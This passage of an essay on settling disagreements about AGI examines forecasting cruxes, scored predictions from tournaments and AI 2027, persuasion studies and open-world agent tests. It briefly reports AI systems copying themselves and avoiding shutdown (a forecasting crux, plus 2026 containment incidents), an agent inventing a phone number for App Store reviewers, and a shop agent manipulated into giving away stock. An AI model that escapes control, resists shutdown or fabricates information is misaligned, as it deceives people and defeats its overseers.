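| The forecast only | 2/3 as good |
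| The value only | 1/25 as good |
| Both | 6.6 times as good |

It is worth testing whether a change in forecast would change someone's mind and also whether a change in values would, because neither may be enough alone. A donor who would still buy bed nets after granting the AGI forecast has a value crux. But if her opponent spent a month changing her values and left her forecast alone, she might still buy nets. The pair would then have two disagreements to work on, one about the forecast and one about values, and they may decide that it isn't worth the trouble.

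Forecasts can also contain value judgments. Two people who both expect an "AI catastrophe" may have different events in mind, a problem Mowshowitz puts first on his list. For example, they may disagree about whether it would be a catastrophe if humanity never settled other planets, if a dictatorship became permanent, or if people chose to die out slowly and pleasantly. When someone asked Twitter readers about 20 such outcomes, the readers disagreed strongly about most of them. Mowshowitz suggests asking how good or bad each future would be relative to the others, rather than sorting them into two categories. Two people should therefore describe what they are forecasting before they grant each other's forecasts.

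Some cruxes don't fit either type neatly. How far to trust a long theoretical argument depends partly on how often such arguments have been right, which people can study, and partly on which mistake they would rather make. Values can also change, though usually more through argument and experience than through data.

### A sequence for one person or a small group

These methods work better in combination. A group of two to six people could complete the following steps in two or three evenings. Someone working alone can take the other side's numbers from published forecasts.

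1. **Choose a decision.** "Where should our next $10,000 go?" is easier to answer than "Is AGI the most important issue?" Write down what the group means by AGI and by catastrophe.
2. **Write answers separately.** Before any discussion, each person notes her choice, her main forecasts, how much she thinks the money would achieve and whose welfare she counts. This keeps the most confident speaker from setting everyone's numbers.
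3. **Swap forecasts, then values.** Grant all of the other person's forecasts and see whether your choice changes. Take them back, grant the values instead, and then grant both.
4. **Look for a double crux.** Start with anything the group could find out this month, such as whether a charity can use more money. If someone can settle the matter with a phone call, make the call before forecasting anything.
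5. **List events that could settle the rest.** Aim for about ten that could happen within three years and that somebody thinks at least 10% likely. Favour those that would mean the same to everyone but that only some of you expect. If an event could be either good or bad news, add a condition that makes it clearly one or the other.
6. **Put numbers on each event.** Each person gives the chance that it happens and her forecast if it does and if it doesn't. Check that the average returns to her present forecast, then keep the two or three events that would do most to change a choice or narrow a gap.
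7. **Commit in advance.** Write down what each person will do after each outcome, who will judge it and when the group will meet again. Without a record, almost any result can seem to be what everyone expected.
8. **Decide what to do about values.** If people still differ after granting every forecast, more evidence won't help this year. They can divide the money or give separately.

Maya and Daniel would probably stop at the fourth step, since their disagreement over 2032 versus 2060 doesn't affect this year's gift. They would need the later steps if Maya were considering leaving her job to work on AI safety, because then the date might matter a great deal.

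## Tests of the predictions each side has made

People who disagree about AI have been writing down predictions for several years, and some can now be scored. The scores are more useful for judging how fast AI improves than how dangerous it is, because nearly every prediction that has come due is about speed.

### The 2022 tournament

The sceptics in the 2023 study came from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, a 2022 contest in which 80 superforecasters and 89 experts also made predictions about the next few years. By 2025, 38 of the contest's 172 questions had answers. The table shows the probabilities participants gave to results that AI later achieved, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

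| What AI achieved | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Its score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Its score on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Its score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI, the superforecasters by more. Better language models led to all four results, so the errors are closer to one mistake than to four separate ones. The olympiad forecasts were about when AI would win a gold medal. The institute counts gold-level performance as a win, which fits the purpose of the question but not its strictest reading.

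*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes an earlier experiment that the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt ran from 2021 to 2023. Superforecasters on the platform Hypermind also underestimated benchmark progress in that experiment, and by the widest margin. Machine-learning researchers had improved by the second year, but the superforecasters kept guessing too low.

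Superforecasters and domain experts both overestimated progress in climate technology, and the domain experts were further off. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while superforecasters had expected $4.50 and domain experts $3.50. Machines captured 0.01 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, while superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and domain experts 0.60 million. Domain experts also expected faster progress than superforecasters did in AI, but there their forecasts were more accurate.

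Across all the questions with answers, the two groups were about equally accurate. Individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat a simple rule that extended the current trend, or even one that assumed nothing would change. Their accuracy was almost uncorrelated with how likely they thought a catastrophe was. The superforecasters' record is therefore a good reason to distrust their dates for new AI abilities, but a weak reason to distrust their low estimates of extinction risk.

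More of the predictions can be checked by 2030. Hadshar reports in *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* that superforecasters gave a 1% chance that Nick Bostrom would say by 2030 that AGI exists. Domain experts gave 9%, but only five of them answered. The outcome also depends on how one philosopher uses a disputed word. A better test is when a single system will first be able to do four things: pass a two-hour Turing test against hostile questioners, answer questions well in many fields, solve interview-level programming problems and quickly learn the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*. The superforecasters' median date was 2060, with a 5% chance before 2035, and the experts' median was 2046. If such a system appears this decade, the superforecasters will have made another large error.

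Later forecasts have been more accurate. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* finds that the median forecast was about right on two benchmarks and fairly close on two others. It was 20 percentage points too low on Cybench, a cybersecurity test, partly because some people expected companies to avoid reporting high scores. But respondents to the AI 2025 forecasting survey were too optimistic about SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software. They expected AI to score 88% by the end of 2025, but the best score was 81%. The Forecasting Research Institute now asks its expert panel about near-term progress on METR's time horizons, which should show sooner whose judgement to trust.

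### How *AI 2027* has fared

*AI 2027* is a story, but Kokotajlo and his colleagues included many numbers in it so that they could check it later. The AI Futures Project published its first grades in early 2026, in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*.

| Prediction | Outcome |
|---|---|
| 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025 | 74.5% |
| Leading company has annualised revenue of $18 billion | About $20 billion |
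| Leading company reaches a $500 billion valuation in June 2025 | OpenAI's valuation was $500 billion as of October |
| Leading company is 3 to 9 months ahead of its rivals | 0 to 2 months, by the group's own estimate |

The forecasters greatly overestimated progress on SWE-bench. The score was 72% when they made the prediction, and it rose by less than a fifth of what they expected. They were more accurate about revenue, and about agents that can use a computer, which they predicted would impress people in advertisements but struggle to find regular users.

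Overall, the group judged that AI was progressing at about 65% of the speed in the scenario. Giving each prediction equal weight raises the figure to 75%, but the group averaged by category because seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power. The figure also depends on which version of a prediction is graded. The 80% time horizon grew at 104% of the pace in a typical run of the group's model, but at only 66% of the pace in the graph they had published, because the graph contained an error. The lower figure is the right one for judging the prediction as readers saw it.

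In August 2026, Lifland and colleagues raised the overall figure to between 70% and 90%. But they had removed the oldest predictions, including the benchmark scores for mid-2025, so the new figure leaves out one of their worst misses. They acknowledged that, contrary to their predictions, China had not merged its AI projects into one national effort and the leading companies were not secure enough to stop the best AI agents. Their largest error was about how much the public would care about AI. They suspect that the survey they chose was a poor measure. That may be true, but forecasters name a measure in advance so that they can't choose another after seeing the result.

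An outside attempt has the same difficulty. *AI 2027 Tracker* (2026) follows 53 predictions from the AI 2027 scenario and rates 27 as confirmed, ahead or on track, four as behind, and 22 as emerging or not yet testable. The scenario is therefore right so far on 51% of these predictions if the last 22 are counted, and on 87% if they are left out.

The group's good scores so far show that it understood the AI industry well, but not that its central claim is right. That claim is about what happens once AI can automate research, and Narayanan and Kapoor could have accepted most of the predictions for 2025. At 75% of the scenario's speed, the Automated Coder would arrive in mid-2027. If it hasn't arrived by then, the group will have been wrong about something the two sides disagree on.

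### Forecasting and persuasion

In a 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people, especially teams with simple automated tools, at forecasting geopolitical events. They predicted the same about persuading people to act against their own interest. They describe their predictions as the median outcome, which means they expected some to be wrong. Because they give no probabilities, nobody can work out how many errors would be too many.

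Recent results already cast doubt on the forecasting prediction. When Metaculus (2026) launched a comparison of people and AI in February, its professional forecasters were still ahead, and Metaculus projected that AI could pass them by mid-2027. In July the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported a statistical tie between the two groups on a regularly updated set of questions. On 5 September an AI won the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal contest with hundreds of entrants, and other AIs came second and fifth, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*.

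None of this quite contradicts the prediction, for several reasons:

- **A tie is not a win.** The best AI on ForecastBench was so close to the superforecasters that chance could easily explain the difference.
- **Many entrants in a contest barely take part.** *AI Forecasting in 2026* (2026) reports that one of Metaculus's own bots came 33rd of 1,130 people in the spring cup, which sounds superb. But it also came 33rd among the 54 people who had answered more than three quarters of the questions.
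- **The questions may be too easy to look up.** Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* complains that some ask about things like Messi's and Ronaldo's goals at the World Cup, which is far from the new political situations its clients bring. The firm sells human forecasts, so it has an interest in saying this, but Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction was about geopolitics too.
- **AI may be borrowing human judgement.** *The Copier Line* examined 527 ForecastBench entries on questions that also had a market price. It found 442 significantly worse than the price and none reliably better. One model's answers followed the prices it had been shown almost perfectly.

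Some AI forecasters have made money by betting against such prices. One developer turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months on Kalshi, a prediction market. This was the sixth-best return in Kalshi's history, so it isn't typical, and we would hear much less about developers who lost money.

Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction, as worded, has not been proved wrong, but it looks weaker than it did in 2025. It assumes that trained people already forecast almost as well as is possible. If so, AI should level off near the superforecasters' accuracy, and continued improvement beyond that level would show that the assumption is wrong, at least for these questions. The Forecasting Research Institute planned to collect new superforecaster answers in autumn 2026, which should help to show whether AI is levelling off.

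Finding cruxes requires conditional forecasts, such as how likely a catastrophe is if governments require safety tests, and it is not yet clear that AI can make these well. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that when the institute tested such questions about a year earlier, AI did significantly worse on them than on ordinary ones.

Hackenburg and colleagues reported in a June 2026 preprint that AI out-persuaded debate champions and was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money. This is strong evidence that AI can be more persuasive than trained people. It doesn't settle the prediction, because a donor who is glad to help a charity hasn't acted against her own interest. A closer test would measure whether AI can talk people into something they later regret, but researchers would have trouble justifying the experiment.

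### New science

In their joint article in Asterisk, both sides predicted that in early 2029 "AIs will not be able to independently discover new science". The certified proof of the Riemann hypothesis is the obvious challenge to that prediction. It was certified in Lean, a language for proofs that a computer can check. The check establishes that every step follows from earlier ones, so people only have to confirm that the definitions and the final statement mean what they should.

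The proof appears to be correct, but it does not fit *Asterisk*'s wording, which requires AI to make the discovery independently, because a mathematician worked on it with Claude. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), a survey of 277 experts and 58 superforecasters, asked for the probability that AI would "solve or substantially assist in solving" a Millennium Prize problem. The Riemann hypothesis is one of these problems, so the proof does fit LEAP's wording.

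OpenAI's results are harder to dismiss as assistance. In October it published 722 mathematical manuscripts from an unreleased model, many with proofs in Lean, and warned that the results without such proofs could contain errors. If people only supplied the problems and the model chose how to approach them, many readers would call that independent discovery. Others would say that a discovery in science also requires experiments. The article doesn't define "independently" or "science", so the two sides could argue about the outcome for years. Of their joint predictions, this one looks the most likely to fail early. Its failure would count against both sides, but more against Narayanan and Kapoor, since the *AI 2027* group only barely agreed with the slower forecast.

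### The best crux of the 2023 study

The 2023 forecasters' best shared crux was whether an evaluator would find that leading AI systems can copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. No evaluator appears to have announced such a finding. The State of AI Report's *AI predictions for 2027* (2026) still treats an agent copying itself outside its environment as an unresolved forecast.

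The incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026 are partial evidence, since a system would have to break into other computers before it could run on stolen machines. But the companies then contained their models. To meet the question's terms, a system would have to keep running while people tried to stop it, and pay for or steal the computing power it needed.

More evidence of this kind may not bring the two groups closer to agreement. Suppose the incidents persuade Blake and Yael, the sceptic and the concerned forecaster in the earlier example, that the finding is now 50% likely. Blake's estimate of the risk becomes 0.21% and Yael's becomes 25%, so the gap grows from 22.7 to 24.7 percentage points. The crux could narrow the gap only if Yael became less worried after years without such incidents, but incidents did occur in 2026.

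### Why passing benchmarks settles so little

A result only favours the side that thought it more likely, and both sides expect AI to pass most existing benchmarks soon.

Suppose *AI 2027* gives an event a 90% chance and Narayanan and Kapoor give it 80%. If the event happens, a reader who thought the two sides equally likely to be right should raise her probability that *AI 2027* is right from 50% to 53%. Now suppose the two sides give a different event chances of 60% and 10%. Starting again from 50%, she should move to 86% if it happens and 31% if it doesn't. The second event is a much better test of the two sides, though both were less confident that it would happen.

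Many of the joint predictions also allow almost any outcome. For example, none of the authors "would be that surprised" if AI couldn't reliably book a flight at the end of 2029, but they wouldn't be wrong if it could. The *AI 2027* group thinks such flaws will plausibly disappear within five years and probably within ten, while Narayanan and Kapoor expect them to last much longer. This disagreement could be tested fairly if somebody fixed a list of tasks and a passing grade now. The authors say they are working together on measures that could distinguish between the futures they predict.

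### Open-world evaluations

One attempt at a better test is CRUX (Collaborative Research for Updating AI eXpectations). Its 17 researchers, including Kapoor and Narayanan, have a range of expectations about AI. In *Open-world evaluations for measuring frontier AI capabilities*, Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues argue for giving AI one long, messy task in real conditions and studying closely what it does.

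Some researchers think benchmark scores can overstate or understate what AI can do. Benchmarks need precise tasks that a computer can mark, and companies can train AI on such tasks, so scores may rise faster than usefulness. But an agent may also fail a benchmark because a website asks it to prove that it is human, which has little to do with the ability being tested. In an open-world evaluation, a person can help the agent past such an obstacle and record the help.

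For the first CRUX task, an agent had to build a simple iPhone app and get it into Apple's App Store. Writing the code was easier than the other steps, which included signing the app, publishing a privacy policy, filling in Apple's forms and passing its review. The agent succeeded after two errors, one of which required a person to step in. It forgot where it had stored the right login details, and it invented a phone number for the reviewers. The attempt cost about $1,000. Building and submitting the app cost $25, and nearly all the rest was spent on checking whether Apple had replied. The researchers told Apple about the result a month before they published it, because thousands of agents could soon be submitting spam.

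Other researchers' tests of this kind have had mixed results. For about $20,000, Carlini had Claude write a C compiler, which turns C code into machine instructions. The compiler could compile the Linux kernel. When Claude ran a small shop, it lost nearly all its revenue through poor planning and discounts. A later version made a profit each week until journalists talked it into giving everything away.

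A single success shows that an agent can do a task, but not that it can do it reliably, which is what the two sides disagree about. An agent that could publish an app in only half its attempts would still have a 50% chance of passing a single trial. To be 95% confident that an agent succeeds more than nine times in ten, researchers would need about 29 successes in a row. Those trials would cost $29,000 if each cost as much as the first attempt, or about $725 if researchers could avoid the expensive checking. Repeating a few tasks would make these evaluations much better evidence without turning them into ordinary benchmarks.

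A test of AI research bears more directly on the dispute. In July 2026 Kirgis and colleagues finished the two case studies that Narayanan and Kapoor later reported. AI agents did all the engineering on research questions from unpublished papers, but the researchers who wrote those papers rejected both results. If agents began to pass such tests regularly, Narayanan and Kapoor would have to take self-improvement more seriously. However, there were only two cases, and researchers may prefer their own answers to a machine's. Future tests should include both human and AI work without telling the judges which is which.

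Researchers could also measure how much freedom people give AI at work by asking how often employees have to approve its decisions, how carefully they check them, how much money it may spend, and whether it may contact people outside the company. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to keep control and spend more of their time exercising it. *AI 2027* predicts that AI companies will hand over more and more of their research to AI. A survey inside those companies could show which prediction is more accurate years before national productivity figures do. One of the State of AI Report's forecasts for 2027 is that an agent will halve its failure rate on new tasks after a month of work for customers, without an upgrade to the model. If that happened, it would suggest AI can learn on the job, which many sceptics think it is far from doing.

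### What interest rates could show

Financial markets offer a different sort of test, because investors lose money when they are wrong. If people expected AGI to make them far richer, they would have less reason to save now. They would have less reason to save if they expected to die, too. In either case borrowers would have to offer higher rates to attract savings. A standard approximation in economics is

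**real interest rate = impatience + (dislike of uneven consumption × expected growth) + yearly chance of extinction**

where the real rate is the rate after inflation. Suppose impatience is 1%, the middle factor is 1 and people expect growth of 2%. The real rate is then 3%. If they came to expect growth of 10% a year, it would be 11%. If they expected ordinary growth but a 2% chance of extinction each year, it would be 5%. Long-term rates should therefore rise well before transformative AI arrives, provided that investors see it coming.

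Low long-term interest rates are evidence that most investors don't expect AGI to transform the economy soon. They are weaker evidence that it won't, since investors could be making the same mistake as the superforecasters. Someone who thinks investors are wrong can't do much to correct the price, because she would have to borrow a great deal for decades. High rates may have other causes, such as governments borrowing more or companies competing for money to build data centres. Rates would also rise whether investors expected AGI to make people richer or to cause extinction, so high rates can't be used to distinguish between those expectations.

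### Bets and advance commitments

A bet can make two people say exactly what they disagree about. Suppose Maya gives an event a 60% chance of happening by 2030 and Daniel gives it 10%. Maya could pay Daniel $35 now, and he would pay her $100 if it happens. Each would expect to gain $25 on average. If neither will accept such an offer, they may be less confident than they sounded.

Bets on catastrophe have to pay the pessimist up front, because nobody can collect after the world ends. In 2017 the economist Bryan Caplan paid the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky $100, and Yudkowsky agreed to pay back $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI hadn't ended the world by 2030. If we ignore interest, the deal favours Yudkowsky only if he thinks the chance of doom by 2030 is above 50%. Most people who fear AI give a much lower figure for that date, so they could turn down the bet without being insincere.

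People can also publish what would change their minds. *Situational Awareness* (2026) is a scorecard for the 2024 essay of the same name, which predicted AGI by 2027. It rates three of the essay's main predictions as on track, two as open, two as too early to judge, and one, that open models would fade, as clearly wrong. For each verdict, the scorecard states in advance what evidence would reverse it, which makes it harder for its author to defend a grade out of pride.

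Organisations rarely commit in advance to changing their priorities if their predictions fail. After 80,000 Hours announced its shift in focus to AGI, a reader proposed that it commit to returning to a broader range of causes if its short timelines proved wrong. In the reader's example, which left the figures blank, it would return if AI investment fell below a certain amount a year or if models failed to reach a certain benchmark by 2030. The proposal was partly meant to reassure people who work on other causes that the change would not be permanent.

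The idea is better than the examples. Sceptics and believers both expect AI to pass most benchmarks, so 80,000 Hours could easily meet the benchmark condition even if AGI were decades away. Investment could collapse in a financial crisis while research continued, or stay high during a bubble. A stronger condition would test the claim that persuaded so many people in November 2026. 80,000 Hours could promise to resume research on other careers if, by the end of 2028, outside evaluators found that AI companies were improving their models no faster than before October 2025.

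Rodriguez's appeal to switch careers can also be reviewed in May 2028, when the 12 to 18 months she gave before a possible point of no return will have passed. She said only that this point could come by then, so nothing that happens will prove her wrong. If she added a probability, people who gave up other work on her advice would know how much to reconsider when the date passes.
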